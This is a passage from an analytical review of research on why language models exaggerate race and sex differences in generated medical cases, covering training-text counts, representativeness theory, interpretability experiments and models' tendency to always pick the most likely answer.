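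Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, made the most direct comparison between training text and generated cases. GPT-4's training data is secret, so they used RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens built to imitate the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. RedPajama contains web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code.

The researchers took the 18 diseases that Zack and colleagues had given GPT-4 and listed words for each disease, race and gender. A program found every mention of a disease and checked the 50 words on either side for race and gender terms. The researchers then compared each group's share of these terms with its share of real patients and of GPT-4's cases.

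Gender terms appeared near 43.27% of disease mentions, and race terms near 8.23%. The printed counts behind the percentages imply different totals, so both are best read as approximate. The table shows how the terms divided among groups across all 18 diseases.

| Group | Share of terms near a disease | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
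| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Women | 43.6% | 50.9% |
| Men | 56.4% | 49.1% |

The text over-represented Black people, relative to their share of real patients, for every disease except hepatitis B. GPT-4 over-represented them even more, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. For hepatitis B, the text slightly over-represented Asian people, and GPT-4 greatly over-represented them.

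Tuberculosis is an exception to this pattern. Hispanic terms were less common near mentions of tuberculosis than Hispanic people are among real patients, but GPT-4 generated too many Hispanic patients. Exaggerating the text's proportions would produce this only if Hispanic terms were already the most common race terms near tuberculosis, which is unlikely because the text under-represented Hispanic people and over-represented White people. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a strong association from a small part of the text, or linked Hispanic people to tuberculosis through a third idea, such as poverty.

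The result for rheumatoid arthritis is just as hard to explain from the text. The counts under-represented women compared with real patients, but for a single sharpening exponent to fit arthritis, multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, the text would have to over-represent women, at about 79% of arthritis patients.

The counts can't establish the gender mix of patients in the text, because a gender term near a disease may not describe a patient. In the researchers' example, "He discovered ovarian cancer", the program would record a man near ovarian cancer. Such terms pull the count for every disease towards the overall mix, which is 44% women. If women were 79% of the arthritis patients in the text, and half of the gender terms nearby referred to somebody else, the count would be about 61% women, below the 66% among real patients. An accurate count of patients would require software that works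 out whom each term refers to.

Another weakness of the race counts is that "black" and "white" are also colours. Medical writing uses "white" in phrases such as "white blood cells", and it isn't clear which word's count is inflated more. The researchers' other explanation is that writers treat White as the default and leave it unstated, as seems to happen in the teaching cases. For that alone to produce the table's ratio of Black to White terms, writers would have to mention race nearly six times as often for Black people as for White people, assuming both groups appeared in proportion to population.

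### A second count, and models trained on the counted text

In *Cross-Care*, published the same month, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near racial terms in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus, using windows of up to 250 tokens. White was the most common racial group for 87 of the diseases, whereas Hansen and colleagues had found more Black terms than White ones overall. The studies used different corpora, diseases, word lists and windows, any of which could explain the disagreement. Both found that Black people were over-represented relative to population. For the 15 diseases with published counts, Black terms make up between 25% and 37% of the race terms.

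US national health surveys give rates by sex for the same 15 diseases. At those rates, in a population with equal numbers of men and women, women would make up 34% to 69% of patients, depending on the disease. In the Pile, women's share of the gender terms ranges only from 37% to 52%. For 11 of the 15 diseases, the sex mentioned more often in the text also has the higher rate in the surveys. For the other four (asthma, bronchitis, mental illness and perforated ulcer), the text mentions men more often, but the surveys show higher rates in women.

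Fitting the log-odds line to these figures, with the text's share in place of the model's, gives a slope of about 0.1 and a small shift towards men. The shares of men and women therefore vary much less in the counted text than in reality. Gender terms that refer to people other than the patients surely account for some of this. If the patients in the text matched the survey figures exactly, around nine in ten of the gender terms would have to refer to other people to account for all of it. Nothing in these counts suggests that the text exaggerates differences between the sexes.

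Chen and colleagues then tested two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, against the text. Both were trained only on the Pile, so the researchers knew exactly what was in their training data. They filled ten templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", with each combination of disease and group, and ranked the groups by the probability the model assigned to the sentences. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

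The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence. They were usually closer to the order in the Pile, especially for gender, but for race the top group often differed between the model and the text. Larger models followed the text's order less closely than smaller ones. Since larger models generally predict text better, this would be strange if models learned simple counts of nearby words.

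One limitation of these results is that the researchers compared counts in text with rates within each group. White Americans are the largest group, so a corpus that described real patients in perfect proportion would mention White patients most for nearly every disease. Indigenous Americans often have the highest rates, so even that corpus would score badly on this comparison for race. The comparison is much fairer for sex, where the two groups are about equal in size.

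The templates also partly measure how much a model favours certain words in any sentence. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first and women first for all 15 diseases. Mistral 7B put men first for all 89 diseases in French and women first for all 89 in Chinese. Rankings that hardly change with the disease give little evidence of what the model associates with each one.

Chen and colleagues also compared several base models with versions that had received further training. None of this training brought the rankings closer to real prevalence, and no model's average correlation with it exceeded 0.35. For Llama 2 70B, instruction tuning and one form of preference training left the order of racial groups mostly intact, while all the variants of that model shifted towards women in English. The researchers conclude that the pretraining mixture matters more than later training. That is plausible for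 the order of the groups, but rankings don't show how much more probable a model makes one group than another.

### Inherited and added bias

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tried to distinguish bias already in a model's training data from bias the model adds. ClinicalBERT is a fill-in-the-blank model with extra training on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black male" into 98 sentences from the notes and compared the probabilities of words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested" with their probabilities in the same sentence about a White man. Soetan then compared the direction of each difference with how often the word appeared in notes about patients of each race.

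In 21 of 32 results (65.6%), the model's bias was in the opposite direction from the bias in the notes. For example, "requested" was nearly twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability after "Black" than after "White". Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself and calls this amplification.

The audit counts reversals in direction, so the 65.6% does not measure amplification in the ordinary sense. If the notes used "refused" twice as often for Black patients and the model made it ten times as likely, the audit would count the result as faithful to the data, even though the generated patient cases showed this kind of exaggeration. Unrelated directions would also be reversed half the time by chance, and a fair coin tossed 32 times gives 21 or more heads in about 5.5% of attempts.

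Soetan describes all 32 results as statistically significant, but the tables list only 17 significant results, so it is also unclear which 32 are meant. The published word frequencies allow a comparison for 16 of the 17, and 13 of those 16 run in opposite directions. This rate is higher than the headline figure, but many of the 16 share the same frequencies because the audit does not separate the notes by sex.

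The frequencies come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, the rate that one occurrence in a sample of 2,100 words would give. The rates for Hispanic patients fit a sample of 2,400 words, and those for Black patients a sample of 13,000. At those sizes, "agitated" appeared once in the Hispanic sample and six times in the Black one. One more or one fewer occurrence could reverse several comparisons.

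ClinicalBERT was built from BERT, a general model already trained on other text, but the audit checks only the hospital notes. An association that contradicts the notes may have come from BERT's training text, so even a well-established contradiction would not show that the association was absent from everything the model was trained on.

We can separate the two sources more cleanly by changing the training text and seeing whether the bias changes. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared opioid prescriptions from models trained on an 89-billion-token healthcare corpus with those from models trained on general web text. The healthcare models over-prescribed for some ethnic groups and under-prescribed for elderly patients, a different pattern from that of the web-trained models. But the patterns also varied between model designs, often unpredictably. So the training text influences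 which groups a model treats differently, but doesn't determine it alone.

### How much the text could explain

For race, the text could explain much of the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues found over-representation that multiplies the odds of a Black person by between 2.4 and 6.1, relative to the US population. If about a third of real sarcoidosis patients are Black, as Xing and Gouliev's results seem to imply, the same over-representation would raise that share to between 55% and 75%, compared with GPT-4's 97%. The upper figure is probably too high, because Hansen and colleagues' list includes several diseases that really are more common in Black people. Starting from 75%, sharpening with an exponent of about 3 would give roughly 97%. That exponent is close to the 2.75 that fitted the sex ratios for multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, but with so many assumptions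 the match may be a coincidence.

The training text leaves much more exaggeration unexplained for sex. GPT-4's log-odds that a patient with arthritis is a woman exceed the real value by 2.98. If women were 79% of arthritis patients in the training text, the text would account for 0.66 of that excess, or a little over a fifth. If the RedPajama counts are right and the text has too few women with arthritis, it accounts for none of the excess, and later steps must produce all of it and also offset the text's shortfall.

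The tuberculosis example suggests that the model learned some associations that don't appear in counts of nearby words. A textbook sentence saying that tuberculosis is more common among immigrants from certain countries adds almost nothing to those counts, but it could be enough for a model to associate the disease with Hispanic patients.

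## How a disease name comes to imply a typical patient

A textbook sentence about who is more likely to catch tuberculosis compares the risks of different groups, so readers can't learn from it which group most patients belong to. The group that a disease most brings to mind is often one that is much more common among patients than among everyone else, and it may not be the group that most patients belong to.

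### Representativeness

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives an economists' account of how people come to mistake a group's distinctive traits for common ones. One example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of over-65s, so they come to mind first. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are.

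The account builds on the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. A type t, such as an age bracket, is representative of a group G if it is common there relative to a comparison group, written −G. The measure is a likelihood ratio:

R = P(t | G) ÷ P(t | −G)

People then overweight the types with high ratios. In one version of the model, a person's estimate of each type's share is the real share times R^θ, rescaled so that the estimates add up to 1. When θ is 0, beliefs are accurate, and the distortion grows as θ rises. In a cruder version, people recall only the few most representative types.

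To apply this to a disease, let G be the patients, −G the people without the disease, and t a demographic group. Suppose group A makes up 30% of people with an invented disease and 10% of people without it. Group B, which is everyone else, makes up 70% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. The ratio is 3 for group A and 0.78 for group B, so the disease brings group A to mind, although 70% of patients belong to group B. With θ = 1, the weights are 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 for group A and 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.54 for group B. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%, group A makes up 62% of the imagined patients.

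| Strength of the distortion | Group A if people overweight representative types | Group A if the real shares are sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0, exponent 1) | 30% | 30% |
| Moderate (θ = 1, exponent 2) | 62% | 16% |
| Strong (θ = 2, exponent 3) | 86% | 7% |

Sharpening the real shares makes a minority smaller, while representativeness can turn it into a large majority. With two groups, the formula becomes a straight line in log-odds:

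logit(believed share) = (1 + θ) × logit(real share) − θ × logit(comparison share)

The slope is 1 + θ, so the model predicts exaggeration, along with a shift that depends on the comparison group. If a demographic group is a small minority of the general population, its log-odds there are negative, and subtracting them raises the believed share of patients from that group. If the comparison group is evenly split, as it nearly is for sex, the last term is zero and the rule is the same as sharpening with an exponent of 1 + θ.

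The predicted distortion therefore depends on the comparison group. If group A also made up 30% of the patients with every other disease at the same clinic, a doctor comparing diseases within the clinic would find nothing distinctive about that share, and the model would predict no distortion.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence by showing 301 people pictures of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys. Thirteen of the girls always wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours. Others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. The share of answers that named the less common colour as the most common one was 35% in the first group and 46% in the second. Results across all their experiments of this type were less consistent, and eight of 11 samples moved in the predicted direction.

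In surveys about politics, respondents overestimated the difference between liberals and conservatives in 109 of 111 comparisons. For race and gender, however, the economists cite many studies in which people's beliefs were roughly accurate, so this kind of exaggeration depends on the subject even among humans.

### Comparing the theory with generated cases

Representativeness can explain some of the reversals by race that sharpening can't. In Ahsan and colleagues' experiments, OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made 69% of sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian. The real shares they cite are 37.6% and 21.1%. Both shares are below half but far larger than the groups' shares of the US population, which is about 12% Black and 6% Asian.

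With the US population as the comparison group, OLMo's figures correspond to a θ of about 0.9 for sarcoidosis and 1.6 for hepatitis B. In GPT-4's sarcoidosis cases, 97% of patients were Black, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.6. These distortions are moderate compared with those for sex, where exponents of up to 5.5 were needed to explain the figures by sharpening. The θ values only describe the distortions, since one free parameter per disease can fit any excess in the right direction.

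For sex, the theory adds nothing beyond sharpening, so it can't explain why the share of men differs so much between GPT-4's arthritis and sarcoidosis cases. It also can't explain the reversals by sex. It predicts that women will be overrepresented among Ernie's hypertension patients and underrepresented among the models' chefs, but the models did the opposite.

### Exaggerating real political differences

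Political opinions allow a closer test, because surveys record both what party supporters think and what other people believe they think. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) fitted the economists' equations to six language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They asked each model 20 times to place the two main US parties on numbered scales, such as one from 1 (government health insurance) to 7 (private insurance). They compared the models' average answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. A second set of questions covered moral values.

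Their first test looks for what psychologists call a kernel of truth, a real difference underneath the stereotype:

model's average for Republicans = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

This has the same form as the log-odds rule above. A γ of 0 means the model is accurate, and a positive γ means it gets the direction of the difference right but exaggerates the size. If the real averages are 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats, and the same γ applies to both, a γ of 0.44 moves them to 4.94 and 3.06. A γ of 1.66 moves them to 6.16 and 1.84, which widens the gap from one point to more than four.

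| | γ, political survey | γ, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 0.44 | not available |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |

On the political survey, every model's answers contained a kernel of truth and exaggerated it more than people's answers did. A party's official position may really be more extreme than its supporters' average. That would raise γ for people and models alike, but it would not explain why the models' values are higher than the human value.

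The averages are less certain than they appear in the table. The survey had only ten questions, and Llama 3's standard deviation was 2.19, several times its average of 0.59. If that is the spread across questions, the average is indistinguishable from zero. Only GPT-3.5 and Gemini look clearly higher than the human figure.

A kernel of truth could exist without representativeness, so the researchers also estimated a coefficient, ε, for how far each party's predicted position moves towards the answers that best distinguish it from the other party. ε was positive in 21 of 24 combinations of model, party and questionnaire, but its standard deviation was larger than its average in 22 of the 24, so this is weak evidence for representativeness.

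On defence spending, the most common Republican answer is 4, but the answer that best distinguishes Republicans from Democrats is 6. On the general liberal–conservative scale, 6 is both the most common and the most distinctive answer. All four models in this comparison placed Republicans higher, relative to their real average, on defence than on the general scale. GPT-4, for example, was 1.36 points too high on defence and 0.89 on the general scale. Representativeness would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of answering about 6 for Republicans on every topic, and two questions aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

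The study's remaining measure, κ, is based on the answer that most distinguishes the parties in a model's responses. It is that answer's likelihood ratio divided by the share of real party supporters who chose it. On the political survey, GPT-4 scored 115, compared with 18 for the real respondents, but Llama 3 and Qwen scored only about 11. Much of GPT-4's score may come from repetition. The researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that gives the same answer all 20 times for Republicans and never for Democrats gets the maximum ratio of 21. Distributional collapse can therefore produce a very high κ even if the model's one answer is close to the real average.

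### Stereotypes with no kernel of truth

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) tested people and models on four inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which have no established meaning for any group. In the direct task, 300 people each looked at four of the pictures and gave three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. In the prediction task, other people guessed what members of two opposite groups would answer, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts. GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model did both tasks, and in the direct task they received an instruction such as "You are a Republican".

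The researchers measured group differences by asking the same two models to guess which group an answer came from, based only on its words. If the groups gave similar answers, the guesses would be right about half the time. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy for three of the five pairs of groups.

| Source of the answers | Task | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | City or country person |
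|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Direct | 49% | 54% | 51% |
| People | Prediction | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | Direct | 51% | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prediction | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 | Direct | 64% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 | Prediction | 79% | 90% | 95% |

People's own interpretations barely differed between groups, so the models' sharp contrasts had almost no basis in real differences. The researchers call this stereotype hallucination. They call the pattern in people's predictions stereotype exaggeration, because those predictions were closer in meaning to real answers than the models' were.

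The difference between people and models is probably smaller than those two names imply. The human predictions also contained group differences that the direct answers mostly lacked, so people invented much of the contrast too. The researchers encouraged this by falsely telling participants that research had found significant differences between the groups. The models' answers were also less varied than the people's, and a classifier can easily sort answers that repeat a few words for each group. Both classifiers were models from the study, so they may be especially good at recognising stereotypes that models share.

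The paper's abstract also reports that the hallucination persisted after fine-tuning, which normally means further training. But according to the methods section, the researchers only put a participant's answers to three pictures into GPT-4o mini's prompt and asked for that person's answer to a fourth. They used the direct task, so they did not test whether personal information reduces invented differences between groups.

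The political and inkblot results are compatible if a model's stereotypes follow real differences that the training text describes and otherwise come from looser associations. Newspapers often report the parties' positions, but hardly anyone writes about how Republicans see inkblots. Medical cases probably include both situations. Many articles discuss sarcoidosis in Black Americans, and the models get the direction of the racial difference right. Writers have less reason to discuss the sex of a typical COVID-19 or hypertension patient, and the models' excess of men for these conditions has little or no basis in prevalence.

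### Changing the patient by changing the disease name

The experiments so far infer a model's associations from its answers, while Ahsan and colleagues looked for them inside OLMo. OLMo's output was as lopsided as GPT-4's, with women making up 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients. The real shares are 64% and 76%, so reaching OLMo's figures would take sharpening exponents of about 6.8 and 2.4. OLMo gave sarcoidosis the higher share of women, although its real share is lower, while GPT-4 ranked the two diseases correctly.

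A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activations at a disease name can't depend on anything after it, including a description of the patient.

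Activation patching is a way to test what those numbers do. The researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. To test whether a disease name carries gender, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a text that names one disease, such as pre-eclampsia, and save the MLP's output in one layer at the last token of the name.
2. Start a second run with a prompt for a different disease, such as colon cancer.
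3. When the second run reaches the same layer at the last token of "colon cancer", replace its numbers with the saved ones, multiplied by a constant c.
4. Let the model write the case, and repeat the process to find the share of women.

With pre-eclampsia as the source and c = 1, 96% of the colon cancer patients were women. The prompt still asked for colon cancer, and only the numbers at one point in the model had changed.

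The researchers repeated the test at different layers and tokens and found that gender was concentrated in the middle layers. The effect was strongest at layer 18, usually at the last token of the disease name, but for rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis it was stronger at an earlier token. In the published version of the study, Ahsan and colleagues report that gender is similarly concentrated in MLP layers in three open models, so the result is not limited to OLMo.

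Copying the activations at their normal strength often didn't flip the patient's gender, and the researchers generally had to multiply them by a factor c of 2 or more. This is possibly because other layers and tokens still carry the original disease's association and counteract the patch. Amplified activations may also lie outside the range that the model normally produces. A successful patch with c = 2 therefore shows that this location can control gender, but it is weaker evidence that the location alone determines gender in an ordinary run.

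The signal also affects gender outside medicine. Copying activations from the word "prostate" into sentences about people in various occupations flipped the gender in 25 of 26 sentences. If the copied activations carried only medical facts, they would be unlikely to change the gender of someone described by their job. The model seems to use the same kind of internal signal for gender whether it comes from a disease or an occupation, which may help explain why both produce lopsided results.

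These experiments show that the model associates the disease name with a gender before it writes anything about the patient. They don't explain why the association is so strong. "Multiple sclerosis" would carry a female signal whether the model had learned the true female share of 76%, had learned an exaggerated share from its training text, or had learned an accurate association that post-training then strengthened. Patching could change the patient's gender in all three cases. The constant c doesn't measure the strength of the association either, because it depends on how strong the intervention must be to override the rest of the model.

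### Race is harder to locate

OLMo's representation of race was more spread out across layers than its representation of gender. Ahsan and colleagues had to patch several neighbouring layers at once, and even then they could only partly change the patient's race. They found effects around layer 4 and again around layers 18 to 20.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a similar spread in three other open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They searched the last four MLP layers for individual neurons whose output pointed towards a racial group. Some of these neurons promoted the group's name, but others promoted countries, languages or surnames. Reversing and amplifying the neurons' effects changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. Because they searched only the final layers, they could have missed a more concentrated signal in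 the middle layers, where OLMo's gender signal was strongest.

These mixed meanings suggest how a disease could imply a race indirectly. In hospital notes that mentioned a patient's language or country of origin but not their race, the terms linked to Black patients included Haiti and the Caribbean. A model that associates a disease with a place might therefore give the patient a race linked to that place, even if the disease and the race seldom appear together in its training text. This would fit the earlier suggestion that models connect tuberculosis with Hispanic patients through a third idea, though Hu and colleagues did not test that disease.

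Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a more direct link in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features that are meant to be easier to interpret. They looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best one responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy). It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. In these models, a disease name can therefore activate the same feature as an explicit mention of race.

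Ahsan and Wallace next asked the models for 500 cases of each of three conditions, both with this feature intact and with it set to zero. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the share of Black patients.

| Condition | Black patients, normal model | Black patients, feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 73% |

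The falls range from about 1.7 log-odds for gestational hypertension to 3.6 for fibroids, so one feature accounts for a large part of the skew toward Black patients. But the table includes only conditions that activate the feature strongly. The feature also responds to the word "Black", so removing it might make a model describe fewer patients as Black for any disease. A condition with no racial association would have been a useful control. The skew also seems to have other sources, because with the feature removed, the models still made 46–73% of patients Black, far above the share in the US population.

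Strengthening the feature also changed the models' predictions about patients' behavior. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether patients in hospital notes were at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning the feature up raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, while the corresponding features for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did cite demographic patterns, but a trace that omits them doesn't prove that race had no influence.

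The single feature had much less effect when the models assessed detailed notes. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or should receive pain medication, and set all the race-related features they had found to zero. This reduced the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, the representation of race may be spread across more of the model and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, it would be difficult to remove the racial association without also removing medical information.

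## Picking the most likely answer every time

A system with accurate base rates can still describe the same kind of patient every time if it always gives the most likely answer. If two-thirds of patients with a condition are women, always guessing "female" is right 67% of the time. Guessing "female" for a random two-thirds of patients and "male" for the rest is right only 56% of the time, because (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

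A model guessing each patient's sex will therefore be right most often if it always answers "woman", and this would be true even if only 51% of patients were women. But the same strategy is wrong for sampling, because a set of practice cases generated this way would contain no men.

### Matching and maximising

Psychologists distinguish maximising, which means always choosing the most likely answer, from probability matching, which means choosing each answer as often as its probability. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* treats them as two policies for turning the same probability into a choice. In its example, seeing long hair raises the probability that a person is a woman from 50% to 73%. A maximiser then says "woman" every time, and a matcher says it 73% of the time. A reader can tell from the maximiser's answers which option is more likely,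 but not by how much.

People often match probabilities, although this makes their predictions less accurate. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid volunteers to predict which shape would bring a reward over 240 trials. The best shape did so 70% of the time. Volunteers chose it about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials and more often after that, especially when there were three shapes instead of two. Baboons mostly maximised. One explanation is that people look for patterns in random sequences and give up when the search becomes too hard.

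Language models tend to pick the most likely answer every time, even when the prompt tells them to give each answer with a stated probability. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. When the stated probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

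Newer models do the same. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, four (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8) chose the more likely letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 answers, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did so in 46 of 3,840.

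Foster also ran three of the models with reasoning switched off, a comparison that Docking and colleagues didn't make in their study of patient cases. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times, compared with 46 times with reasoning on. Its answers without reasoning were varied, but they didn't follow the stated probabilities either. The experiment shows that reasoning can turn varied answers into uniform ones, but it can't show whether reasoning strengthens an association between a disease and a group, because the letters carry no stereotypes.

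In a related game, the best strategy was to choose at random, picking each option a certain proportion of the time. Foster read 68 of the models' replies, and at least 48 gave the right proportions but then argued for a single choice. One reply noted that the ideal player would flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". A request for one patient also requires a single choice.

### Best guesses across a population

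Dong, Schein and colleagues worked out how much assigning each person to their most likely group can distort the estimated makeup of a population in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024). They assume the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives people a 70% probability of belonging to a group, 70% of them do. These best guesses put everyone in the largest group if the available information reveals nothing about individuals, and cause no distortion if it identifies everyone perfectly. Between these extremes, a group's share can't be overstated by more than the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) had already shown that even the most accurate possible classifier may have to exaggerate a majority when its information is weak.

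Dong and colleagues measured the effect on 6.4 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered. A commercial data company had estimated the probability that each voter belonged to each racial group, and generally recorded only the most likely group. As a result of both steps, the company undercounted Black voters by 28%. About 16 points of that came from errors in the probabilities, and the other 12 from recording only the most likely group.

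The best guesses were right for 84.4% of voters. Labels drawn at random from the company's probabilities were right for 77.6%, but they halved the total variation distance from the true racial mix, from 0.075 to 0.037. A third method assigned all the labels together so that the totals matched the probabilities. It did as well as random draws on the racial mix and was right for 84.1% of voters, almost as many as the best guesses.

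That third method works only if the program has access to the whole set of people. A language model that answers each request in a new conversation works without access to the patient descriptions it has already written. It can either give the most likely answer each time or reproduce the proportions by choosing at random, but not both.

### Fifty cases with the sex removed

Tsintsiper and colleagues tested forced guesses about patients. Clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. Each case gave the patient's age, symptoms, history, examination and test results. The researchers gave the cases to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. They ran each case ten times at each of three temperatures (0.2, 0.5 and 1.0), which produced 500 answers per model at each temperature.

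In the first experiment, the models had to answer "male" or "female". In the second, they could also abstain. In the third, the researchers stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, then compared the lists for the male and female versions of each case.

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Female" answers, temperature 0.2 | 70% | 58% | 62% | 36% |
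| "Female" answers, temperature 0.5 | 70% | 59% | 61% | 37% |
| "Female" answers, temperature 1.0 | 72% | 59% | 60% | 38% |
| Abstentions when allowed, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 84% | 58% | 80% |
| Lists with a different diagnosis, temperature 0.2 | 62% | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| Lists with a different diagnosis, temperature 0.5 | 78% | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Lists with a different diagnosis, temperature 1.0 | 90% | 80% | 74% | 72% |

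All the shares of "female" answers differed significantly from 50%, but 50% is not the base rate for these cases. A diagnosis can help predict a patient's sex even when sex is irrelevant to the diagnosis. For example, more women than men have depression. To be right as often as possible, a model would label each case with the sex more common among such patients. If 35 of the 50 conditions were more common in women, that model would answer "female" 70% of the time, as GPT-4o mini did. Without the real sex ratio for each case, these overall shares don't show whether a model is biased.

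Models that shared the same accurate base rates and always gave the most likely answer would label every case identically. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 33 percentage points more often than Gemini, so the two must have disagreed on at least 33% of cases. At least one of them was therefore not giving the most likely answer based on accurate base rates.

### What 100% means for a specialty

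As with psychiatry, all four models gave the same answer every time at a temperature of 0.5 for rheumatology and haematology ("female") and for cardiology and urology ("male"). (The paper's discussion lists cardiology among the specialties often labelled female, but its results show the opposite.) Answers varied more for endocrinology, where the share of "female" answers ranged from 60% for DeepSeek to 100% for Claude. For pulmonology (lung medicine), Claude answered "male" 55% of the time and the other models 95–100%.

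Since the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, at least 38 specialties had only one case. A result of 100% may mean ten identical answers about one invented patient. Endocrinology and pulmonology had 20 answers per model, from two cases each. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers it, but provides little information about the rest of the specialty. A different psychiatric case, such as a patient with alcohol dependence, might have produced "male" every time.

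The consistency still shows that at least some of the models gave "female" a probability well above two-thirds before the temperature had any effect. If a model gave a psychiatric patient a two-thirds probability of being a woman, a temperature of 0.5 would raise this to 80%, and ten answers in a row would all be "female" about one time in nine. The chance of four such models doing this independently is about one in 7,500.

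Those high probabilities don't mean the models had strong evidence about the patient. When the prompt allowed abstention, GPT-4o mini abstained every time, even on the psychiatric cases it had always labelled female. This would be consistent with a forced best guess, where the model gives the same answer every time on weak evidence. Training to avoid assumptions about people could also explain the abstentions.

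A model's overall tilt towards one sex also depends partly on the answers that the prompt allows. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini gave "male" and "female" equally often when it could abstain, although only 37% of its forced answers had been "female". When Claude could abstain, 75% of its remaining answers were "female", up from 59% when it had to choose.

### Different diagnoses for men and women

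In their third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues combined the ten repeats for each version of a case by keeping the five diagnoses with the best median ranks. At a temperature of 0.5, the lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58–78% of cases, depending on the model. They conclude that the patient's sex affects the models' diagnostic reasoning.

The paper reports no comparison between two sets of answers for the same sex, so it's unclear how often the lists would have differed even if the sex had stayed the same. For every model, the lists differed more often at temperature 1.0 than at 0.2, so random variation probably accounts for some of the differences. Between half and two-thirds of the lists still differed at 0.2. This may reflect a real effect of sex, but answers vary somewhat even at that setting.

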